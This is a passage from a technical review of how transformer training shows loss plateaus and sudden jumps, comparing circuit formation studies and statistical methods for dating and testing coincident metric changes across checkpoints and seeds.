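| 0 | 11% | 16% | 2.11 |
| 1 | 25% | 44% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 48% | 88% | 0.005 |
| 3 | 72% | 99% | 0.002 |

Only β varies in this table, and all three metrics change with it. Most of the drop in loss occurs while first-layer attention is still at 25%, so metrics that depend on the same circuit need not reach their midpoints at the same time.

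In a simulation that started with all three factors at zero, ξ rose first. Only a change in ξ lowers the loss at that point, and only if the task has more labels than the input contains. This explains why the slow phase mattered. Once ξ had grown, α and β rose quickly and the loss dropped.

A formula with three quantities leaves out most of a network's weights, but this simplification has some theoretical support. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a class of tasks that includes multi-step reasoning, the training of attention models can be confined to a region described by a handful of interpretable coordinates. By the end of training, the minimal transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* had learned only the three quantities that make up the induction head. Both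 results concern simplified settings, so they do not establish that circuits in large models form along so few dimensions.

### Plateaus in in-context n-gram learning

A model that multiplies two weights is at a stationary point when both are zero, meaning that the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, show that transformers have similar points at each partial solution of a prediction task. Each sequence in the task follows its own random rule, in which the next token depends on the previous *n* − 1 tokens, and the model has to work out the rule from the sequence. A *k*-gram estimator does this by finding earlier occurrences of the last *k* − 1 tokens and counting which tokens followed them.

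During training, the loss falls in steps, and its plateaus match the losses of the 1-gram, 2-gram and longer estimators. Varre and colleagues explain why these plateaus occur.

1. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is an average, over sequences, of a product. One part of the product is the error in the predicted probabilities, and the other is the effect of the weight on the logarithms of those probabilities.
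2. Suppose the model implements the *k*-gram estimator for some *k* below *n*. A small change in any weight then has an effect that depends only on the sequence's rule and its last *k* − 1 tokens.
3. One can therefore average the errors over all sequences that share the rule and those tokens. Given only that information, the model's predictions are already correct on average, so the errors cancel.
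4. The slope is zero, although a model that used one more token would do better.

The cancellation is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, so Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. It occurs partly for a reason similar to that in the two-weight example. In their construction, the unused head outputs zero and the next layer does not use that output, so changing just one of these has no effect.

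They also trained a two-layer model on rules that depend on two previous tokens, with five possible tokens and sequences of 32. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over earlier tokens. On the next plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous token. By the end, one had moved to the token before that. The steps in the loss thus coincided with changes in what the heads compute, while the learning rate stayed constant.

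The theorem explains why training slows at these points, but it does not predict when a model leaves them. Varre and colleagues leave the escape to future work. They show attention patterns during the plateaus but not during the drops in loss, so their results do not reveal whether attention or loss changed first.

### Attention that improves before the loss

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, used a different task and measured attention during the plateau itself. They trained a one-layer transformer to take 16 numbers and output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair (modulo 17). Each sum depends on exactly two inputs, so the right attention pattern is known. They measured progress as the share of attention that goes to the inputs each output needs.

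This share rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150 it increased noticeably while the loss barely fell. Two signs of poor performance also weakened during this period. The model had been repeating the same output many times in a row, and its activations at different positions had become almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

Gopalani and Hu then intervened on the attention. Multiplying attention at the correct positions by ten from the start of training made the loss fall sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 delayed the fall. When they fixed the attention pattern at its final state and trained only the later layers, the plateau disappeared. The improvement in attention therefore helped cause the fall in loss, and it was under way well before the loss fell.

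Fixing the MLP layer at its final state did not remove the plateau, because the bottleneck was learning where to attend. The two-weight example is too symmetrical to describe this task, since fixing either weight at 1 would remove its plateau.

Reddy attributes the abruptness of such falls to nested softmax functions. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which has no softmax, and still saw a plateau followed by a sudden fall. An abrupt fall therefore doesn't require a softmax in the attention layer, though one can make the transition steeper. The result is compatible with the product explanation, because linear attention still multiplies several weight matrices together.

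### Several circuits in phases

A copying task needs only one circuit, so it cannot show whether metrics keep jumping together when a network goes through several circuits. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) changes Reddy's task so that copying no longer works. It uses three assignments of labels to classes, called tasks in the paper. Each input contains four items labeled according to one of these tasks, followed by a target whose class is not among the four. The network has to work out which task applies and recall the target's label under it.

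With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps. A different circuit accompanied each one.

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Target attends to itself | Target attends to itself | The target only |
| 2 | About 75% | Target attends to the labels | Target attends to itself | The target and the labels |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Target attends to the labels | The target and the item–label pairs |

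Minegishi and colleagues marked phase boundaries where accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps. They measured each attention pattern separately in both layers, and the scores shifted at those boundaries.

In one of two further tests linking the circuits to the accuracy, each network was trained with everything removed except a single phase's circuit. The networks levelled off at the accuracy of the corresponding phase, and a network given the phase 3 circuit reached 100% without stopping at the earlier plateaus.

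The other test predicted the accuracy of the phase 2 circuit from what it computes. In a simplified version with two tasks, the target has two candidate labels, one under each task. No class appears twice in an input and no two classes share a label. If one of the candidates is attached to another item, it cannot be the target's label, so the other candidate must be right. With *K* classes, this happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and the network otherwise guesses between two options:

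accuracy = ½ + 2/(*K* − 1)

This gives 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the phase 2 attention pattern matched these predictions almost exactly. This match is stronger evidence than timing, because few other mechanisms would give the same three numbers.

The formula also shows that a phase can disappear from the accuracy curve. As *K* grows, phase 2 accuracy approaches the 50% that the network gets by ignoring the context. In the original version with three tasks, networks with 128 or 256 classes seemed to go straight from phase 1 to phase 3, which Minegishi and colleagues attribute to the same effect. The number of visible jumps therefore depends on the data as well as the circuits.

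### Circuits that change while accuracy stays smooth

When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, accuracy rose smoothly instead of in steps. One head kept the phase 1 pattern throughout, while the other showed the phase 2 pattern at around step 30,000 and ended with the phase 3 pattern. By step 30,000, this second head's attention to the labels had become large in the first layer, and the target's attention to itself had increased sharply in the second layer. Networks with 4, 8 and 16 heads also improved smoothly, as did networks with four or five layers.

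A head's attention can therefore change abruptly without a jump in accuracy. The loss jumps when the circuit that is forming is the bottleneck for the whole network. If other heads already perform part of the task, or several circuits develop at different rates, the loss can fall smoothly. A lack of simultaneous jumps is weak evidence that a network did not reorganize, especially in large models, which have many heads.

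To find such changes, researchers have to measure heads individually. Averaging over the two heads here would have halved the change, and averaging over hundreds would have hidden it. But with more measurements, more jumps will also coincide by chance.

The evidence for the hidden change is weaker than the evidence for the three phases because it consists of attention patterns, which do not show that the second head's temporary pattern affected any predictions. One could test this by removing that head at step 30,000 and checking whether accuracy falls towards its phase 1 level.

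### A selector that the model ignores at first

If parts of a circuit form during a plateau, a suitable metric should detect them before the loss falls. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, built a task to measure how far in advance this happens. Each of many base strings has *K* possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. A model that ignores the selector does best by spreading its probability evenly over the *K* answers, which gives a loss of ln *K* (3.0 nats for *K* = 20). A model that uses the selector can reach zero loss.

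A four-layer transformer with about 600,000 parameters reached the ln *K* plateau within a few hundred steps, stayed there for hundreds or thousands more, and then improved rapidly. Sahasrabudhe describes the internal order as a head committing to the selector, then "synergy" (presumably the joint use of the base string and the selector), then the drop in loss. The paper doesn't measure synergy or report when it occurs, so the evidence covers at most two of the three steps.

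Sahasrabudhe tested whether the model used the selector by shuffling the selectors among the examples in a batch and measuring how much the loss rose. This increase, the selector gap, is zero if the model ignores selectors. The gap appeared before the loss dropped for every *K*. Its lead averaged 52% of the waiting time, which is the number of steps until the loss falls below half of ln *K*, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

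The size of this lead depends partly on the thresholds. The gap counts as present once it exceeds 0.1 nats (about 3% of the plateau loss for *K* = 20) for three evaluations in a row, whereas the drop is dated to when the loss has fallen by half. In the two-weight example, the loss has fallen by 3.3% at time 2.57 and by 50% at time 4.16. Applying both thresholds to that single curve therefore gives a lead of 38% of the waiting time, even though only one process is involved. Dating both metrics at the same fraction of their total change would remove this effect.

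The reported steps are also inconsistent. For *K* = 20, Sahasrabudhe gives step 2,750 for the selector gap and step 8,700 for the drop, a lead of 68%. Elsewhere in the paper, the waiting time for *K* = 20 at the standard settings is 3,950 or 3,200 steps, which would make the lead 30% or 14%. The figure of 8,700 is close to the 8,750 reported for *K* = 36, so it may belong to a different run.

Removing individual heads gives limited support for the idea that one of them commits early. Before the transition, removing any head raised the loss by at most 0.022 nats. In the middle of the transition, removing the most important first-layer head raised the loss by 1.72 nats for *K* = 20, compared with 1.07 for the next most important head. For *K* = 10, the corresponding increases were closer, at 1.41 and 1.30 nats. These results show that a head became important while the loss was falling, but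 not that it was already important during the plateau.

Most of the results come from a single seed (42). Where Sahasrabudhe used three seeds, the standard deviation of the waiting time was between 22% and 71% of its mean. For *K* = 36, the mean was 10,867 steps and the standard deviation was 3,349. Because the waiting time varies this much, the timing of a jump in one metric can't safely be compared with the timing of a jump in another metric from a different run. Delays between metrics within a run are still meaningful, but they should be averaged over many seeds.

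The task also shows how one circuit can move many losses together. Sahasrabudhe tested 200 base strings at several checkpoints and counted a string as solved if the model got at least 80% of its answers right. For *K* = 20, no strings were solved at about half the waiting time, 1.5% were solved at 96% of it, and 87% were solved at 149%. A mechanism for reading the selector would help with every string, which explains the joint improvement. But the 80% threshold makes the change look more sudden than it was. Average accuracy at four successive checkpoints was 8%, 19%, 51% and 87%.

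Measurements of the loss surface support the theory of near-stationary points. On the plateau, the surface curved upwards in some directions and very slightly downwards in at least one, so the model was at a saddle point. Successive movements of the weights on the plateau had almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04, but the similarity rose to about 0.8 at the drop. This similarity is thus another metric that can jump when the loss drops, and such a jump would be expected whenever a model leaves a saddle.

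### Probes for the hidden variables of a grammar

Researchers can test probe accuracy in the same way if they know which hidden properties a model needs. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three others. Those expand in turn, and the third round of expansion produces the visible tokens. The model sees every token except the last, which it has to predict. For the tests, Parley used sentences in which every symbol expands into three others, so each sentence has 27 tokens.

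Because the grammar is known, Parley could calculate the loss for a model that uses only part of its structure. Predicting from the two preceding tokens gives 1.21 nats, because the model cannot tell whether both tokens belong to a group of three or the second belongs to a pair that excludes the first. Knowing that the last three tokens form a group lowers this to 0.69 nats (ln 2), the loss for two equally likely tokens. Later stages require knowledge of higher levels of the tree. The model's loss plateaued near the calculated values.

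Parley then trained linear probes to recover three hidden symbols from the activations at four checkpoints, one for each stage of the loss.

| Checkpoint (step) | Stage of the loss | Hidden symbol that probes newly recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Two preceding tokens, group size unknown | None of the three |
| 16,384 | Group of three recognized | Parent of tokens 22–24 |
| 262,144 | Two levels of the grammar | Parent of tokens 19–21 |
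| 2,097,152 | All three levels | Symbol that covers tokens 1–9 |

Each time the loss had reached a lower plateau, the probes could recover the symbol the model needed to get there. This is good evidence that the stages correspond to different internal representations. The calculated losses make this evidence more convincing than probe accuracy alone, which could rise for a property the model never uses.

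The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether probe accuracy jumped before, with or after the fall in loss. Each is 8 to 16 times further into training than the one before it, and both metrics changed somewhere in between. Parley reports that the exact position of a checkpoint within its stage does not qualitatively affect the results. Probe accuracy therefore probably stays fairly level while the loss is on a plateau, which is evidence against it jumping long before the loss fell. A shorter lead or delay is still possible, and detecting it would require probing many checkpoints during each fall.

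*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) found the same correspondence without probes. It used a grammar in which every symbol expands into two, producing 32 tokens after five levels. It measured how the similarity between a model's activations at two positions depends on the distance between them. A hidden symbol that governs a stretch of text should make the activations along that stretch more alike.

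In the fourth layer, the similarity extended further at each stage. On one plateau it stood out only between neighbouring positions, on the next it reached a distance of three, and then it reached distances of four to seven. This measurement needs no labels or trained classifier, so a probe's ability to learn cannot explain the result. But Cagnetta and Acevedo also used only one checkpoint per plateau (and one at the start of training), so their results do not establish the order.

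### Comparison of the tasks

In most of these tasks, the jumps coincided with a change in the mechanism researchers had identified. Where measurements were frequent enough to show the order of changes, the internal metrics changed before the loss or at the same time.

| Task | What changed | Order | Did the known mechanism change then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a label from context | Accuracy, attention in both layers | Together, after a slow phase | Yes, an induction circuit formed |
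| Sums of neighbouring numbers | Loss and accuracy abruptly, attention gradually | Attention first | Yes, but it began to form during the plateau |
| In-context n-grams | Loss, attention patterns | Unknown | Yes, between plateaus |
| Identifying the task, one head per layer | Accuracy, loss, attention scores | Together at each boundary | Yes, a different circuit in each phase |
| Identifying the task, two heads per layer | Attention scores of one head | No jump in accuracy | Attention pattern changed, effect on predictions unknown |
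| Using a selector | Selector gap, loss, direction of weight movement | Selector gap first, by an uncertain amount | Probably, but the role of one head during the plateau is unclear |
| Tree-structured grammar | Loss, probe accuracy | Unknown | Yes, new hidden symbols became recoverable between plateaus |

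## Statistical tests of whether jumps coincide

In small models with a known circuit, researchers can check whether the changes occur in the order expected from the mechanism. With larger models, people usually judge by eye whether two curves jump together. A proper test needs an estimate of when each jump occurred, the uncertainty in that estimate, and an estimate of how often unrelated jumps would coincide by chance.

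### Dating a jump

The simplest date is the interval between neighbouring checkpoints in which the metric changes most, known as the steepest slope. Noise easily moves it. Take a metric that follows an S-curve,

*m*(*t*) = *L* + *A* / (1 + exp[−(*t* − *t*₀)/*w*])

where *L* is the starting level, *A* the height of the rise, *t*₀ its midpoint and *w* its width. If *w* is 500 steps, the metric takes about 2,200 steps to go from 10% to 90% of the rise. With checkpoints every 250 steps, the largest increase between neighbours is at most 12.4% of *A*, and the next largest is then 11.7%. If each reading has an error of 5% of *A*, each increase has an error of 7%, so the steepest interval is largely a matter of luck.

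Fitting the whole curve makes use of every checkpoint. When several checkpoints fall on the rise, the standard error of the midpoint is roughly

(σ/*A*) √(6*w*Δ)

where σ is the error of one reading and Δ is the checkpoint spacing. In the example this is 43 steps. The formula assumes that the errors at neighbouring checkpoints are independent, which is optimistic, because each checkpoint's weights developed from the previous one's. If the whole rise falls between two checkpoints, the standard error is Δ/√12, or about 290 steps for a gap of 1,000.

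Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the prefix-matching curve (a flat start, a rise and a plateau) and take the first bend as the date of the jump. This bend marks the start of the jump, while *t*₀ marks its middle. For a metric that climbs steadily from step 4,000 to step 6,000, the first method gives 4,000 and the second gives 5,000, so a comparison needs to use the same method for all its metrics.

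A third option is to use the step at which the metric crosses a threshold. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recommends the first crossing, because some runs fall back below the threshold long after the transition. To avoid storing unneeded checkpoints, the study first scanned each run every 100 steps without saving the weights. It then retrained the run from the same seed, saved only the steps of interest, and checked that the weights matched those of the first pass.

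### Change-point methods

A change-point method divides a curve into segments and, in its simplest form, treats the metric as constant within each one apart from noise. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe the usual approach, which is to minimize

Σ *C*(segment) + β*m*

Here *m* is the number of change points and *C* measures how badly the model fits a segment, commonly as the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean. Without the penalty β, the best fit would put every checkpoint in its own segment. Two standard penalties are 2*p* (the Akaike criterion) and *p* ln *n* (the Bayesian criterion, or BIC), where *p* is the number of parameters that each change point adds and *n* is the number of checkpoints. If *C* uses squared deviations, these penalties require dividing it by the variance of the noise.

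Their algorithm, PELT, finds the exact minimum. Let *F*(*s*) be the lowest cost for the first *s* checkpoints, with *F*(0) = −β. Then

*F*(*s*) = min over *t* < *s* of [*F*(*t*) + *C*(*t* + 1 to *s*) + β]

where *t* is the last change point before *s*. PELT computes *F* for each *s* in turn. It discards any *t* for which *F*(*t*) + *C*(*t* + 1 to *s*) is at least *F*(*s*), since that *t* can never be the best last change point later on.

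For the readings 1, 2, 1, 8, 9, 8, a single segment has a total squared error of 74.8. A change after the third reading lowers this to 1.3, and adding the penalty of β = 5 per change gives 6.3. Further changes could reduce the error by at most 1.3 and would each add 5, so PELT returns one change.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, compares the averages before and after each candidate date *t*. With *T* checkpoints, the standard statistic for one change in the mean is

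√(*t*(*T* − *t*)/*T*) × |mean after − mean before|

and the date is the *t* that makes it largest. Its square equals the drop in squared deviations from splitting the curve at *t* (73.5 in the example), so for a single change point the two methods give the same date.

Neither method can show that a jump happened. On a steady climb from 1 to 12 in twelve readings, PELT with β = 5 finds three evenly spaced change points. A random walk would also produce change points, and a single outlier can create one, as with Rahbar's change at step 256. Researchers therefore need to check separately that a step fits the curve better than a smooth rise does.

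### Change points in grammatical ability

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) applied these methods to the training of a language model with about 125 million parameters. They trained it on 100 million words with one seed and saved checkpoints at uneven intervals up to step 30,800. At each checkpoint they tested it on all 67 categories of BLiMP, the grammar test that Chen and colleagues ran on BERT.

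Their metric uses perplexity, the exponential of a sentence's average loss per token. For each category, they summed the perplexities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then took the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. The metric is continuous, but the most improbable sentences dominate the sums. A sentence with an average loss of 10 nats adds as much to a sum as 148 sentences with an average loss of 5 nats.

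In 34 categories the model preferred the grammatical sentences both early and late in training, in 9 it preferred them only later, and in 24 it preferred the ungrammatical ones throughout. Manna and colleagues then dated the change in each category with CUSUM and with ruptures, a change-point detection package. They conclude that a critical phase of structure formation culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000, but a count of the dates in their tables gives little support for that.

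| Date of the change point | Categories, CUSUM | Categories, ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 5,000 | 42 | 29 |
| 5,000–7,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 7,000–10,000 | 1 | 18 |
| After 10,000 | 22 | 0 |

Only two of the 67 CUSUM dates fall in the critical phase, although Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method. The first group's average date, step 7,351, combines many very early dates with several very late ones. For 63 of the 67 categories, the two methods give dates more than 2,000 steps apart.

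The CUSUM formula in the study probably explains some of this, because it uses the plain difference between the two averages, without the square-root factor. Near either end of the run, one of the averages covers only a few checkpoints and is noisy, so the largest difference tends to occur there. If the metric changes at a constant rate, the plain difference is the same at every candidate date, and noise alone determines where the largest difference occurs.

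The ruptures dates take only five values (3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750), possibly because the package by default considers only every fifth data point as a candidate. Choosing at random among these five dates would give an average of 6,630. The three groups average 6,234, 6,994 and 6,798, all near that figure, so their closeness to one another is not evidence of a shared event.

Manna and colleagues also report that the sizes of the attention weights began to differ between layers around steps 4,000 to 6,000, and say this coincides with the change points. The grammatical change points are too scattered to support that. The listed warm-up is 32,000 steps, longer than the period they analysed, so the learning rate would also have been rising throughout.

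### How surprising a coincidence is

Suppose a run has 15 intervals between checkpoints, each metric jumps exactly once, and every interval is equally likely. The first metric can jump anywhere. A second, independent metric has a 1 in 15 chance of jumping in the same interval, and three further metrics all match the first with probability

(1/15)³ = 1/3,375

If only one of those three is independent and the other two follow from it, the probability is 1 in 15, so four matching curves are no more surprising than two.

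Assuming that jumps are equally likely in every interval also understates the probability of a chance match. Many metrics change early in training, and when checkpoints are widely spaced, those changes fall into a few intervals. If *pᵢ* is the probability that a jump falls in interval *i*, two independent metrics match with probability Σ *pᵢ*². Suppose four intervals each receive 20% of jumps and the other eleven share the rest equally. Two metrics then match about one time in six, and three further metrics all match the first about once in 156 cases. Counting a jump in a neighbouring interval as a match raises these probabilities.

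Selective reporting has a larger effect. If a researcher knows when induction heads formed, tracks 20 unrelated metrics, and reports only those that jump at the same time, the reported matches are coincidences.

| Result with 20 unrelated metrics and 15 equal intervals | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one matches the chosen jump | 75% |
| At least three match it | 15% |

Three matches therefore occur by chance in about one case in seven instead of one in 3,375. A researcher who has no particular jump in mind and looks for any interval in which four of 20 metrics jump together will find one about half the time.

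Unless researchers fixed the metrics and the window in advance, their simulation of chance matches should repeat the whole search, including picking the best matches.

### The test with several seeds

A single run gives only one coincidence, however many metrics jump. Several runs allow a stronger test because they can help distinguish a scheduled change from an internal one. If a scheduled change at step 6,000 causes both metrics to jump, they will do so near step 6,000 in every run. The timing of an internal change can vary with the seed, so the metrics should jump together early in some runs and late in others.

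The table shows invented dates for two metrics in eight runs with the same schedule.

| Run | Metric A jumps | Metric B jumps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,200 | 5,400 | 200 |
| 2 | 6,900 | 7,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 4,100 | 4,500 | 400 |
| 4 | 7,800 | 7,900 | 100 |
| 5 | 5,900 | 6,500 | 600 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 6,300 | 100 |
| 7 | 4,700 | 4,800 | 100 |
| 8 | 8,600 | 9,000 | 400 |

The average gap is 250 steps, although the dates of each metric range over about 4,500. A shuffle test measures how unusual this is.

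1. Keep the dates of metric A in place and assign the eight dates of metric B to the runs in a random order, so that most pairs combine different runs.
2. Compute the average gap again.
3. Repeat for many random orders, or for all 40,320 possible ones.
4. Find the share of orders with an average gap no larger than the real one.

The average gap over all orders is about 1,660 steps. Only the real order and one that swaps the B dates of runs 5 and 6 give a gap of 250 steps or less. The probability of such a close match by chance is therefore 2 in 40,320, or about 1 in 20,000.

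If every jump had fallen between steps 5,900 and 6,100, the average gap would be even smaller, but shuffling would barely change it, so the test would find no link within runs. Either the schedule or an internal change that happens at nearly the same step in every run could produce this result. Researchers would have to change the schedule to tell which was responsible.

Passing the test does not rule out every outside cause. If each seed also changes the order of the data, an unusual stretch of text arrives at a different step in each run and could move both metrics. Loss spikes also occur at different steps in different runs and could have the same effect. Using one data order for all the runs and varying only the starting weights removes the problem with data order, and a record of the loss shows where spikes occurred.

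The test also cannot correct for arithmetical dependence. Two metrics computed from the same numbers will move together within every run, and adding seeds will only make the result look more significant. A single quantity that grows smoothly, but at a different speed in each run, would also pass, because the test detects a shared cause whether or not it is abrupt.

### Published dates for more than one metric

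Few studies report when several metrics change in each training run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* comes closest. For each of 35 models, Aoyama and colleagues dated the change in four metrics: prefix matching, a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score, the model's accuracy in continuing a repeated random sequence, and the average rank the model gives the correct token. They describe all four as changing at around the same time, with accuracy slightly later.

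They repeated six combinations of batch size and context length with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the date for prefix matching was about 2% to 16%, depending on the combination, and always less than the distance between neighbouring checkpoints. With a batch of 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, for example, the standard deviation was about 50 steps and the checkpoints were about 300 steps apart. A shuffle test needs dates that vary by more than their errors, so these runs are poorly suited to it.

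*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) notes that its formula cannot explain differences between seeds, because it predicts a single time of emergence for each training configuration. It also reports that five public Pythia suites change at the same token count, as the formula predicts. However, the standard Pythia models share a warm-up schedule, so either that schedule or an internal cause could explain why they change together.

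Jumps that coincide across seeds can occur at different times when the configuration changes. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for when each metric jumps, and the timing depends more steeply on batch size for accuracy than for prefix matching. The table shows the times that the formulas give for two settings.

| Batch size and context length | Prefix matching starts to rise | Accuracy starts to rise |
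|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 2,048 (as in Pythia) | Step 410 | Step 450 |
| 16 and 128 | Step 10,400 | Step 48,100 |

The two jumps look simultaneous at Pythia's settings but are far apart at the smaller settings. The second row may exaggerate the gap, since Aoyama and colleagues also plot a model with exactly those settings, and its delay looks slight on a logarithmic axis. Even so, jumps that coincide under one configuration may not coincide under another. Accuracy improves only once the correct token ranks first, so a delay would not require a second internal change.

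*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compares two less closely related metrics: the induction score of each head, and how strongly the losses on two tokens vary together when the weights change slightly. The public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart near the transition, so the study used a small transformer trained with frequent checkpoints. The induction score began to rise just before the second metric rose for repeated parts of a sequence. The second metric showed no such change for parts that did not repeat, which is evidence against a general disturbance of the weights. Repeating the experiment with many seeds would provide the transition times needed for a shuffle test.

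### Hidden Markov models

Instead of dating metrics one at a time, researchers can fit one model to all of them. A hidden Markov model assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states, and that the next state depends only on the present one. In state *k*, the list of metrics *z* follows a normal distribution with its own averages and covariances:

*z*ₜ ~ N(μₖ, Σₖ)

The fit estimates these distributions and the probabilities of moving between states, then assigns a state to each checkpoint. A change of state marks when the metrics as a whole shifted.

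In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach to the study of training. They trained 40 networks with different seeds on each of several tasks and computed 14 metrics from the weights, such as their overall size and variance. They chose the number of states by the BIC on held-out runs.

When small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 113, runs with different seeds went through different sequences of states. The share of time that a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variance in how long it took to reach 90% accuracy. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a run that learns late spends longer in the states that come before learning. But some runs skipped certain states and learned sooner. After Hu and colleagues added a normalization layer and reduced the batch size, the networks learned about 30 times faster and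 all went through the same sequence of states.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, all 40 networks also followed the same route. Hu and colleagues describe this training as smooth, but the hidden Markov model still divided it into states because it has to represent gradual change as a series of steps, as PELT does with a steady climb. A change of state therefore marks only a candidate event, which is how Barez and colleagues describe it.

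van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained five sizes of Pythia with nine new seeds each, making ten runs per size with the originals. They fitted five states to statistics of the weights. The table gives the average step at which each change of state occurred, with its standard deviation across seeds, in thousands of steps.

| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
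|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

In the smallest model, the four states after the first change last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. Cutting a steady drift into equal pieces would place the changes at almost the same steps, so they are poor evidence of separate events.

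The 160-million-parameter models all changed state for the first time at step 2,000, the first checkpoint after Pythia's warm-up. A measure of how far the models' linguistic representations shifted between checkpoints also peaked around step 2,000 and then declined, roughly following the learning rate. An outside schedule would produce both results, although an internal change with very regular timing could look the same.

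Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes, entered one state early, and never made the usual change to the next. The states therefore helped to identify unstable runs, and the deviation appeared long before accuracy fell.

van der Wal and colleagues propose comparing the changes of state with the formation of circuits such as induction heads in each seed. They warn that the early changes may be too consistent across seeds for this to be informative, and that researchers may need to intervene in training instead. At 160 million parameters, the shuffle test would have nothing to work with, because all ten runs have the same date for the first change.
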